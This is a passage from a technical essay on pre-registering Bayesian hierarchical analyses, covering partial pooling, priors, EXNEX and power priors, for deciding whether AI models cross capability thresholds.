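# Bayesian hierarchical models as pre-specified analyses for AI capability evaluations

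## Capability thresholds, analysis plans and Bayesian inference

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as fixing bugs in a real code base or planning a laboratory protocol. AI developers run these tests partly to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of performance at which the developer or a regulator has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards. The data are usually limited. *HiBayES*, which introduces the UK AI Security Institute's framework for analysing evaluations, reports that solving a single task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens. An evaluator may therefore have only ten attempts on each of a few dozen tasks from which to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

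A Bayesian hierarchical model can extract more information from such data by estimating the success rates of all the tasks together, so that results on one task inform the estimates for the others. It also yields a probability that the AI model exceeds the threshold. One proposal is to write this analysis down before the run, together with the probability at which the developer will act, so that nobody can adjust either after seeing the results.

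The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 shows why the analysis matters, because it reports three results close to their cut-offs. The first test used 45 software problems, each estimated to take an engineer at least an hour, and the cut-off was a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials. The model solved 21 of the 45, or 47%. On a suite of AI research tasks, it scored 0.604 against a cut-off of 0.6. In a trial where PhD-level experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a virus, access to the model raised scores 1.97-fold, and the cut-off was an increase of more than 2-fold. The text gives no interval for any of these figures, so a reader cannot tell whether a second run, or another 45 problems of the same kind, would have put a result on the other side of its cut-off.

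### Thresholds and cut-offs

Those cut-offs belonged to an older version of Anthropic's safety framework. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Anthropic will consider the policy's threshold for automated research met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities start to improve at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Once the threshold is met, the company plans, among other things, to log all critical AI development activity and to pursue unconventional security projects.

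Evaluators cannot run repeated trials of a capability such as "substitute for the entire research staff", so they use a set of tasks as a stand-in and choose a cut-off so that a low score makes the capability unlikely. Anthropic described its 0.6 cut-off this way: a score below it would rule the capability out, and a score above it would call for closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, but Anthropic still judged that the model could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It relied partly on a survey of 18 heavy users among its staff, none of whom thought the model had crossed the threshold. Evaluators can use a statistical model to estimate the probability that the true score exceeds 0.6, but not to determine whether 0.6 was the right cut-off.

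OpenAI also defines its thresholds in words. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, says that OpenAI now believes its Astra model meets the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards.

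Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This is probably only a modest obstacle to fixing an analysis in advance, because the plan has to come before the results but can be written after the policy. A developer that chooses its tasks a week before the run can still fix the analysis the day before.

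### What an analysis plan fixes

A statistical analysis plan sets out, before anyone sees the results, how the analyst will treat the data and which results will lead to which decisions. The practice is most mature in clinical trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration now has draft guidance on trials that use Bayesian analysis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template in which researchers commit to the exact model version, the verbatim prompts, the sampling settings and token limits, the treatment of refused or malformed answers, the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. They also disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. A Bayesian plan must specify the prior in addition to these items.

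Each of these items takes a choice away from the analyst, and some of those choices could reverse a result. The simplest example is dropping tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 problems. If someone found after the run that four of the failed problems had faulty graders and removed them, the rate would rise to 21 of 41, or 51%, which is over the threshold. Even if those graders were faulty, an analyst who checked only the failed problems would miss any faulty graders among the solved ones. A plan therefore states grounds for exclusion that apply to every task.

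Stopping an evaluation early can inflate the reported success rate more than most people expect. A model whose true success rate on a task is 40% has a 17% chance of succeeding in more than half of ten attempts. If the evaluator stops as soon as successes outnumber failures, the chance of reporting a rate above 50% within the same ten attempts rises to 59%. An analysis plan therefore fixes the number of attempts or specifies when the evaluator may look at the data and what would justify stopping.

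Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on the choice of summary statistic and statistical model. On one task in the Opus 4.5 card, where the model had to build tools around a weaker model, Anthropic set the threshold at 0.9. The best score was 0.975 but the mean was below 0.9, so the verdict depends on which of them counts. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, reports an estimate of how much AI progress had accelerated. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analyst put the break in the trend. The choice of breakpoint therefore determines whether the estimate shows that the rate of progress had at least doubled.

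Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to sway a later estimate, under 2,430 combinations of AI model, prompt, question and rule for outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. That study concerns behavioural experiments, and the same paper treats ordinary benchmarking as more constrained because the test set and the metric are fixed. Threshold evaluations probably leave researchers an amount of freedom between these two. The tasks are often fixed, but Anthropic refined the prompts for its autonomy tests by studying the model's failures. This is sensible if the aim is to draw out everything the model can do, but the refining has to end before the attempts that count begin.

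A plan also changes how researchers report an inconvenient outcome. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined whether benchmark scores reflect a single underlying ability or several. Its plan specified a rule for choosing the number of abilities, and the rule selected one. A three-ability model showed economically relevant benchmarks separating from the rest, but the plan had marked that model as exploratory, so the study reports its hypothesis as not supported. Without the plan, the researchers could easily have presented the three-ability model as their main result.

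Researchers do not always follow their plans. The same study aimed for 180 to 220 base models and ended with 89. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of medically important omissions in chatbot answers, planned to give every response in its main phase a structured score but gave one to only 245 of 3,600. It also skipped a registered check of those scores against physicians' judgements. Readers know this because both studies listed their deviations, which they could not have done without a plan.

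### Prior, likelihood and posterior on one task

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at one task and succeeds on 4. The unknown is θ, the rate at which it would succeed over a very long run of attempts. In Bayesian inference, the analyst uses a probability distribution to describe what they know about θ, and updates that distribution as data arrive.

The prior is the distribution of θ before the attempts. A uniform prior makes every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of θ. If the attempts are independent, it is proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)¹⁶. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior.

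A beta prior makes the arithmetic easy for a success rate θ. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), and Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Four successes and sixteen failures therefore turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(5, 17), whose mean is 5/22, or about 0.23. This is slightly above the raw rate of 0.20 because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success and one extra failure.

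A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior. The 95% interval here, which leaves 2.5% at each end, runs from 0.08 to 0.42. Given the prior and the assumption of independent attempts, there is a 95% probability that θ lies inside it, which is the interpretation people tend to want from an interval. The posterior also directly gives the probability that θ exceeds the threshold of 0.5, which is about 0.4%.

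These results depend on the prior, and quite strongly with 20 attempts. With the same attempts, a Beta(10, 10) prior, which is centred on 0.5, would have given a Beta(14, 26) posterior with a mean of 0.35. The plan should specify the prior because anyone who can choose it afterwards has considerable freedom to choose the answer.

### Pooling across tasks

Estimates from ten attempts are less precise. Under a uniform prior, two successes in ten give an interval from 0.06 to 0.52. A few dozen intervals that wide, one for each task, give little information about any single task. There are three broad ways to combine them.

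No pooling means estimating each task's success rate from its own attempts alone. A task with no successes in ten attempts gets a very low estimate, even if the model solved every similar task most of the time. Complete pooling treats all the attempts as attempts at one task with one success rate. This overstates the precision of the estimate if the tasks differ, and they nearly always do. Partial pooling estimates each task's success rate from its own data and the data from the other tasks. The estimate falls between the task's own rate and the overall rate, and is closer to the overall rate when the task has few attempts or when the tasks have similar rates. A hierarchical model does this by treating the tasks' success rates as draws from a common distribution, which it also estimates from the data.

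### Accuracy on these tasks or on tasks like them

A plan must also define the quantity being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US standards institute of its own publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The point estimates may be close even when the uncertainty differs greatly.

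Suppose the model solved 21 of the 45 software problems on all ten trials and the other 24 on none. This pattern is extreme but plausible, since AISI describes tasks that models always or never solved in its data from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. The model's accuracy on these 45 problems is then 47%, below the cut-off, with almost no uncertainty. For the wider population of similar problems, the evaluator has in effect only 45 observations, because repeating each problem ten times added no information. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the population rate runs from about 33% to 61%, and the probability that the rate exceeds one half is about one in three. Complete pooling would count 450 independent attempts, narrow the interval to between 42% and 51%, and lower that probability to 8%.

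The same results therefore support "no", "one chance in three" and "one chance in twelve", depending on what the analyst chose to estimate and how. With data like these, a hierarchical model would give a figure near one in three, because it would estimate very large differences between tasks and so pool them very little.

For a capability threshold, generalized accuracy is usually the quantity that matters, because developers are concerned with more than a model's performance on 45 specific bug reports. Estimating it assumes that the tasks resemble a random sample from the population of interest. Problems chosen from a public benchmark because they take longer than an hour may not represent any wider population. A plan that claims to estimate generalized accuracy should at least name the population.

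### How far practice has come

Some evaluators use hierarchical models. AISI has a framework for applying them, and NIST demonstrated generalized linear mixed models, a family of hierarchical models for outcomes such as pass or fail, on results from 22 frontier models. NIST says that AI evaluators do not commonly use these mixed models. The AISI and NIST demonstrations both used public benchmarks, and neither was used to decide whether an AI model had crossed a capability threshold.

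Some evaluations of frontier models have also been preregistered, with simpler statistics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its prompts, scoring scripts and pass/fail criteria in a version-controlled file, then ran five trials per model in each of its invented physical frameworks. IatroBench registered classical significance tests. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) constrained its researchers the most. They registered their protocol on March 25, 2026, before the models it would apply to existed, and made the first eligible release the confirmatory test.

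Two queries on a single preprint server found no evaluation of a frontier model that had fixed a Bayesian hierarchical model in advance as its primary analysis. This is weak evidence that no such evaluation exists. Current reporting practices would also make one hard to verify. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Its reporting format leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems.

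Among developers, Anthropic comes fairly close with its virology trial. It registered two thresholds in advance, an uplift of more than 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures per protocol. It observed an uplift of 1.97 and an average of 5.8 critical failures. Anthropic called the thresholds highly conservative and said it might revise them. In its account of the trial, it does not say how sure it would have to be that the true uplift was below 2 before treating that threshold as uncrossed.

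## How the model pools tasks and difficulty levels

To state how confident it is that a threshold has been crossed, a developer needs a statistical model that connects individual attempts to the relevant success rate. For pass-or-fail tasks, the simplest hierarchical model can be written in four lines.

### The equations

An AI model makes n_j attempts at task j and succeeds y_j times. Each task belongs to a difficulty level d, such as easy, medium or hard.

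- y_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)
- logit(p_j) = α + δ_d + η_j
- η_j ~ Normal(0, σ²)
- σ ~ a prior chosen in advance

The binomial line treats the attempts at a task as independent, with the same success rate p_j each time. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows for AI agents, states the same condition for its statistics on repeated attempts. An agent that kept notes from one attempt to the next would violate this condition.

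The logit of a rate p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Logits of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to rates of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Effects on this scale can add up to any number, and the success rate will still be between 0 and 1. Here α is the AI model's ability, δ_d is the effect of the difficulty level, and η_j is how much easier or harder task j is than other tasks at its level. With an ability of 0, a level effect of −1.5 and a task effect of 0.5, the logit is −1 and the success rate is 27%. Adding a constant to α and subtracting it from every δ_d would leave all the success rates unchanged, so the analyst also has to add a constraint, such as making the level effects sum to zero.

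The third line makes the model hierarchical. The groups are tasks, and σ is the between-group standard deviation, which the model estimates along with its other parameters.

The sum α + δ_d describes a typical task at difficulty level d, whose success rate can differ a good deal from the mean across tasks at that level. If the typical task has a logit of −2, its success rate is 12%. With σ = 2, the mean success rate is about 22%, because the easier tasks raise the mean by more than the harder ones lower it. A threshold of 20% would fall between these two figures, so the plan has to specify which one to compare with it.

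### Ability and difficulty

Psychometricians have long scored exams with nearly the same model. In the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, the logit of the probability that a person answers a question correctly is the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies it to AI agents, with one ability for each agent and one difficulty for each task. Given a random success and a random failure from the data used to fit it, the model gives the success the higher probability about 94% of the time.

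Putting agents and tasks on one scale also shows how many tasks the strongest agent would probably fail. *CWE-bench* (2026) reports a Rasch model of four attempts by each agent on each of 250 security tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rate was 77% for the strongest tier of agents and 42% for the weakest. The strongest agent had a predicted success rate below 50% on 66 tasks, although that count ranged from 48 to 78 when the researchers refitted the model to resampled data.

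An evaluator who tests a single AI model cannot separate ability from difficulty in this way. If the AI model succeeds on a task 20% of the time, the task may be hard or the AI model may be weak, and the evaluator would need other test-takers' results to tell which. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, that item response theory measures ability relative to a population. An AI system's score can therefore change when researchers add other systems, and the population of AI systems changes constantly. Both problems would matter for a threshold set on the ability scale, but they matter little for a threshold on a success rate, because the rate depends only on the sum of the effects.

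The model can include further terms, such as effects for the scaffold, the software that gives an AI model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) added these effects and reported how reliably nine agent benchmarks ranked systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was at least 0.93 for ranking fixed pairs of AI model and scaffold. For ranking AI models across scaffolds, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.84, and unlimited similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. Absolute scores, which a threshold depends on, were less reliable than rankings. Pooling across tasks does not reduce uncertainty from the scaffold, so a plan should either name the scaffold as part of the system under test or test several scaffolds.

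### Tasks that an AI model always or never solves

On most of the 165 tasks in AISI's GAIA data, AI models succeeded on either all ten attempts or none. A binomial model with one success rate per difficulty level cannot reproduce this pattern. At a rate of 50%, ten attempts would all have the same outcome only 0.2% of the time.

A beta-binomial likelihood adds a step. Each task's success rate θ_j comes from a beta distribution with mean p_j, and the successes are then binomial with rate θ_j:

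- θ_j ~ Beta(φp_j, φ(1 − p_j))
- y_j ~ Binomial(n_j, θ_j)

The parameter φ controls how tightly the rates cluster around p_j. If φ is very large, every θ_j is close to p_j and the model reduces to the ordinary binomial. If φ is small, most rates are close to 0 or 1. With p_j = 0.5 and φ = 0.2, about 77% of tasks would have ten successes or ten failures in ten attempts.

AISI found that a beta-binomial model predicted the GAIA data better than a binomial one, and recommends the beta-binomial for agentic evaluations. The comparison is weaker evidence against binomial models than it sounds, because AISI's binomial version also had a normal task effect, which alone can produce tasks that an AI model always or never solves. For a typical rate of 50%, the distribution of success rates has two peaks once the task effect's standard deviation, σ, exceeds about 1.4. Much of the beta-binomial version's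 advantage probably came from drawing a separate rate for each combination of task, AI model and reasoning effort. This lets it represent a task that the weaker of two AI models always solves and the stronger never does, which a shared task effect cannot do.

With only one AI model under test, the normal task effect and the beta distribution both describe differences between tasks, and their effects are hard to separate using the data. An evaluator can therefore drop η_j and keep the beta distribution, which makes the pooling easy to see. For a given φ and p, the estimate for a task with y successes in n attempts is (φp + y)/(φ + n), as if the AI model had made φ extra attempts and succeeded at the level's average rate, p. If a task has no successes in ten attempts and the average rate at its level is 50%, its estimate is 1% when φ = 0.2 and 25% when φ = 10.

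When tasks have almost identical results, the estimate of φ can grow without limit and give them all the same rate. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which uses a shared beta prior to compare candidate artifacts for AI agents with a handful of pass-or-fail runs each, prevents this by capping φ at 100. At that cap, a group's own data still has a weight of 10/110, or 9%, after ten attempts.

AI models pass some agentic tasks on only some attempts, rather than always or never. *Bank-World* recorded eight attempts on each of 25 tasks, for six combinations of AI model and setting. In every combination, between 11 and 19 tasks had at least one full pass but fewer than eight. A plan should therefore estimate φ from the data, with a prior that allows both patterns.

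*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) tested a more flexible version that mixes up to four beta distributions, although a single one was enough in every fit on the largest benchmark, which had 3,600 science questions. The study had 80 recorded runs per task for 104 pairs of AI model and benchmark, and used five runs per task to predict measures of success over 60 runs, such as the chance that all 60 succeed. The pooled model's average errors were 1.4 to 6.5 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 points for estimates calculated from the raw success rates. When there were as many runs as the measure required, direct estimates were more accurate than the pooled model. Pooling seems to help most with questions that cannot be answered directly from the data, such as whether an AI model that failed a task five times would succeed at least once in 60 attempts. It also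 does not replace adding more tasks. With 30 tasks and five runs of each, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

### How much a task's own data count

In the version with normal task effects, the strength of pooling depends on how σ compares with the noise in a task's own results. If an AI model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the logit of that share has a sampling variance of roughly s² = 1/(np(1 − p)). For ten attempts with a success rate near 50%, s² is about 1/(10 × 0.25) = 0.4.

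The analyst then has two sources of information about the task's true logit. One is the task's own result, with variance s². The other is the centre for its level, α + δ_d, around which the true values vary with variance σ². Combining two normal sources by Bayes' rule means weighting each by the inverse of its variance, so the weight on the task's own result is

(1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/σ²) = σ² / (σ² + s²).

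If σ = 0.1, the weight is 0.01/0.41, or about 2%. If σ = 1, it is 1/1.4, or 71%. Suppose the centre is 50% and the AI model solves a task in seven of ten attempts. The estimate for that task is barely above 50% if σ = 0.1 and about 64% if σ = 1. With the same centre, 95% of tasks have success rates between 45% and 55% if σ = 0.1, and between 12% and 88% if σ = 1.

More attempts increase the weight on the task's own data. With 40 attempts, the weights rise to 9% and 91%. Rates far from 50% reduce that weight, because the logit is noisier there. At a rate of 10%, ten attempts give s² = 1.1, and the weight for σ = 1 drops to 47%. The formula fails for a task with no successes or no failures, because the observed logit is infinite. Software that fits the original equations can handle such tasks, so the formula is best used to see what a prior implies.

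### The prior on σ

Since σ controls the pooling, the plan's prior for it can affect the verdict, especially when the data determine σ poorly. With ten attempts at each of 45 tasks that have identical true rates near 50%, the variance of the observed logits would be about 0.4, with a standard error of 0.085. A true σ of 0.3 would add only 0.09 to that variance, so the data could hardly distinguish σ from zero, even though the weight on a task's own data would be 18% at σ = 0.3 and zero at σ = 0. With five tasks, the standard error would be about 0.28, and even σ = 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

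The prior therefore matters most when there are few groups. A suite may have dozens of tasks but only three difficulty levels. If the analyst also treats the level effects as draws from a common distribution, the model has to estimate that distribution's standard deviation from only three groups.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed that a poorly chosen prior on σ can distort the estimates, using data on the effects of coaching for a US college admissions test at eight schools. With a uniform prior on σ, most of the posterior for σ lay below about 20 points. A popular alternative, an inverse-gamma prior on σ² with both parameters set to 0.001, was meant to be uninformative, but it concentrated the posterior for σ near zero and pulled the schools' estimates together. The data never completely rule out σ = 0, however different the groups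 look, so a prior with a sharp peak there can dominate the result.

When Gelman kept only three of the schools, the uniform prior gave σ a posterior with a very long tail of implausibly large values, which would have led to too little pooling. A half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and declines slowly, removed most of that tail. Gelman gave it a scale of 25 points, a little above the σ he expected. He recommended starting with a uniform prior on σ, switching to the half-Cauchy or a related prior when there are fewer than about five groups, and avoiding the inverse-gamma.

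Later work mostly supports Gelman's objection to the inverse-gamma prior but has not settled on one replacement. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argued for the half-Cauchy as the default. In most of the settings simulated in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates of σ, though inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage. By his 2018 blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman had come to favour a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. On the logit scale, that prior puts only 0.3% of its probability above σ = 3, which is probably too little for tasks that an AI model always or never solves.

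A prior that is vague on one scale can be extreme on another. Gelman's scale of 25 was in test points. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) used a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 for log-odds in simulated cancer trials. At the median of that prior, about 85% of patient groups would have response rates below 1% or above 99%. Such extreme rates are implausible for tumour responses, but less so for success on agentic tasks.

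The opposite can happen with a beta-binomial model. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses a prior meant to allow a wide range of values for the two beta parameters. That prior gives their sum, φ, a mean of 20,000 and only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being below 100. This may do little harm on a benchmark with thousands of items per task. With ten attempts per task, the analysis would start from almost complete pooling, although large differences between tasks could still outweigh the prior.

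Longjohn and colleagues also give a simulated example in which the prior largely decides the outcome. Two AI models, A and B, score identically on two large tasks, and B does slightly better on a third task with 200 questions. A conventional bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero. The Bayesian interval excludes zero and correctly favours B, because the prior also correctly favoured B. The prior was centred on 52.5% for B and 50% for A, and it carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task. If both priors had been centred on 50%, the estimated difference would have been about a tenth as large.

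Evaluators can catch such problems with a prior predictive check, which AISI recommends. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate results from them and check whether those results are plausible. Gelman regarded vague priors as provisional and advised changing them if the posterior made no sense. A pre-specified analysis doesn't allow such changes once the real results are in, so evaluators have to make them beforehand, using simulated data.

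The plan should also say what to do if the computation fails. The software approximates the posterior with several chains of random samples, and AISI checks that the chains agree, that the sampler reports few or no numerical failures, and that the samples carry enough independent information. Without a planned response to a fit that fails these checks, the analyst will be choosing a new model after seeing the results.

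### When tasks are not exchangeable

Drawing all the task effects from one distribution assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, evaluators have no reason to expect any task to score higher than another. Evaluators usually do have some reason, and the tasks they worry about most may be the ones that differ from the rest.

Suppose that results on many harmless tasks put the centre at 10% and σ at 0.5, and that the AI model solves a dangerous task in eight of ten attempts. With those values, the hierarchical model estimates a success rate of 29% on the dangerous task and a probability of about 1% that the rate exceeds one half. Using only the ten attempts on that task and a uniform prior, that probability would be 97%. A developer relying on the pooled figure would conclude that the AI model almost certainly fails the task more than half the time, despite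 its eight successes.

Pooling can just as easily overestimate a dangerous capability. If success rates on the harmless tasks centre on 90% and the AI model solves the dangerous task in only two of ten attempts, its estimated success rate on the dangerous task is 71%, with a 99% probability that the true rate exceeds 50%. The developer might then add safeguards against a capability that the AI model rarely shows.

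In a full analysis, the outlying task would raise the estimate of σ and weaken the pull somewhat, but dozens of other tasks that resemble one another would keep that increase small. If the plan's decision depends only on the average over all tasks, one dangerous task will barely affect it under any model.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add known features of the tasks to the model as covariates. The equation becomes logit(p_j) = α + δ_d + βx_j + η_j, where x_j might be the number of steps in the task or the time an expert would need. Tasks then have to be exchangeable only with others that have the same covariates, and σ measures the differences the covariates don't explain.

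Such covariates also allow inferences about a single system without a population of test-takers. Burden and colleagues described each of 69 tasks in a simulated 3D arena by the size, distance and position of a reward, and used these features to infer each agent's navigation and visual abilities separately. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, used a language model and written rubrics to rate benchmark items from 0 to 5 on their demand for each of 18 capabilities. For coding agents, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) extends item response theory to predict success on individual tasks using properties of the task and its environment. Covariates help only if they capture what makes the dangerous task different. Difficulty for humans may not capture this, since AI models can do well on tasks that people find hard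 and fail on tasks that people find easy.

Another option is to pool only within clusters, giving the dangerous tasks their own centre and σ. *Precision Generalized Phase I-II Designs*, a paper on dose-finding trials, forms the clusters from the data by grouping patients with similar outcomes. Evaluators could instead define the clusters in advance by subject matter, which would be easier for outsiders to check. But if a cluster has only three dangerous tasks, the prior will almost entirely determine its σ.

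An evaluator who does not know which task will stand out can give the task effects a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t. A normal distribution pulls a task harder towards the centre the further away it lies, whereas the pull of a t distribution weakens once the task is far enough away. In the example of the dangerous task, a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale of 0.5 raises the estimate from 29% to 67%.

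The last remedy comes from cancer research. A basket trial tests one drug on several diseases, usually in patients who share a genetic mutation, and each disease forms a "basket". Baskets are often small, so trial statisticians pool them with hierarchical models much like the one above. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* explains that patients with the same mutation may respond to a drug in similar ways, which gives the statisticians a biological reason to pool. Evaluators need a comparable reason to pool tasks, such as a shared skill, and being in the same benchmark is a weak one.

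The exchangeability-nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, allows for a basket that does not belong with the others. With some prior probability, often 50%, a basket's effect comes from the common distribution. Otherwise it comes from its own prior, and the model analyses that basket alone. The model then updates this probability using the data. The table shows the results of each approach for the dangerous task, with eight successes in ten attempts and a centre of 10%.

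| How the analysis treats the task | Estimated success rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, uniform prior | 75% | 97% |
| Normal task effects, σ = 1 | 56% | 67% |
| Normal task effects, σ = 0.5 | 29% | 1% |
| Student's t task effects, scale 0.5 | 67% | 85% |
| EXNEX, σ = 0.5, even prior odds* | 77% | 97% |

*The separate prior is normal on the logit scale, centred on a rate of 50% with a standard deviation of 2.

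This task is so far from the others that EXNEX treats it as almost completely separate. Less extreme cases are harder. Daniells and colleagues simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients, tuning each method to give a false positive in 10% of baskets when the drug worked in none. When it worked in one basket, the false positive rate in the others rose to 16.9% under the ordinary hierarchical model and 11.8% under EXNEX. When the drug worked in more baskets, the hierarchical model's rate reached up to 42%.

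Pooling could also hide a real effect. In a version of the simulation with baskets of unequal size, the drug worked only in the smallest basket, which had seven patients. The hierarchical model detected the effect in 64% of simulations, compared with about 69% to 70% for the other methods, including separate analysis of each basket.

Pooling still improved detection when results were averaged over many random patterns of response. The hierarchical model detected 87.5% of effective baskets, compared with 81.5% for separate analysis, but false positives rose from 2.3% to 5.0%. EXNEX kept most of the gain, with 86.0% detected and 3.2% false positives. These trials are similar in size to a small evaluation, but their response rates were all between 0 and 50%, so the figures may not apply to tasks that an AI model always or never solves.

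Daniells and colleagues also proposed a version of EXNEX that sets each basket's prior probability of pooling based on how closely its results match the others'. The strictest setting pools a basket only if its observed response rate exactly equals another basket's. In the trials with equal baskets, this setting kept false positives at or below about 11%, and on average it still detected more of the effective baskets than separate analysis did. An evaluator could pre-specify such a method, even though it uses the results to decide what to pool, by fixing the formula and the cut-off in the plan.

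## Borrowing from earlier model versions

A developer testing a new version of an AI model usually has results from the previous version, often on the same tasks and with many more attempts. Statisticians call it borrowing when an analyst uses such outside data in the current estimate. Borrowing is tempting because attempts at agentic tasks are expensive and the developer has already paid for the old ones.

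Model versions are not exchangeable, because they come in order and the latest is expected to score highest. The most obvious way to borrow from earlier versions ignores this order. It treats versions as another set of groups in the hierarchical model, with α_v ~ Normal(μ, τ²), where α_v is the ability of version v. This would pull the estimate for the newest version towards the average of its predecessors, which usually lowers the estimate when the capability is dangerous.

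Regulators scrutinize borrowing in drug trials because a company can make approval easier by borrowing from its own successful trials. Borrowing from a weaker predecessor similarly favors an AI developer by making it easier to conclude that the new model is below a capability threshold and can be released without further safeguards.

### Power priors

One alternative is to count the old data at a discount. A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1 before combining it with a starting prior p₀:

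p(θ | old data, a₀) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ × p₀(θ)

The analyst ignores the old data when a₀ = 0 and counts the old attempts as if the new version had made them when a₀ = 1. For pass-or-fail tasks, if the old version succeeded y₀ times in n₀ attempts and the starting prior is uniform, the power prior is Beta(1 + a₀y₀, 1 + a₀(n₀ − y₀)). The analyst then adds the new version's successes to the first parameter and its failures to the second.

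Suppose the old version succeeded in 33 of 100 attempts, the new version succeeds in 16 of 20, and the threshold is a 50% success rate. The counts are invented, and the example uses a single task to keep the arithmetic simple.

With full borrowing, the posterior is Beta(50, 72), and the probability that the new version exceeds the threshold is about 2%. If the analyst gives the old data a tenth of its full weight, the posterior is Beta(20.3, 11.7) and the probability is 94%. With no borrowing, the posterior is Beta(17, 5) and the probability is 99.6%.

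Full borrowing makes the new test almost pointless here. The old results alone would put the probability that the new version exceeds the threshold at about 0.04%. Even if the new version had succeeded in all 20 attempts, that probability would have risen to only about 10%. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes the same problem in trials with children. Without a discount, the adult results would often meet the criteria for success on their own and would outweigh the results in children.

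### How many attempts a prior is worth

A discount factor of a₀ = 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how much old data there is. The prior effective sample size, which is the number of new observations that would carry as much information as the prior, is easier to interpret. For a Beta(a, b) prior, it is usually a + b. For a power prior, it is roughly a₀n₀, as Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *From priors to performance*, a tutorial on borrowing in clinical trials. With a₀ = 0.1, 100 old attempts therefore count as about 10 new ones.

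The FDA suggests comparing this number with the planned size of the new trial. In the example, full borrowing gives the old version five times as much weight as the new one, and discounting the old data to a tenth gives it half as much weight as the new. A plan could set a limit on this ratio, such as never letting old data outweigh the new attempts. Outsiders would find such a limit easier to debate than an exponent alone.

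A prior built from earlier data is often equivalent to far fewer observations than the data contain. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of the drug secukinumab for a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials had given 513 patients a placebo, with response rates from 12% to 37%. A hierarchical model of those trials produced a prior for the new placebo group with an effective sample size of only 36 to 38 patients. Two other published methods gave values between 26 and 91 for nearly identical approximations of the same prior, so a plan that caps the prior effective sample size should also name the method used to calculate it.

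The 513 patients were worth so little because the trials differed from one another, and enrolling more patients in each would not have removed those differences. The same reasoning applies to model versions. Suppose the new version's success rate differs from the old one's, on the logit scale, by a random amount with standard deviation ω. The old version's observed logit has sampling variance s₀² = 1/(n₀p(1 − p)), so as a guide to the new version it has variance s₀² + ω². The matching discount is

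a₀ = s₀² / (s₀² + ω²).

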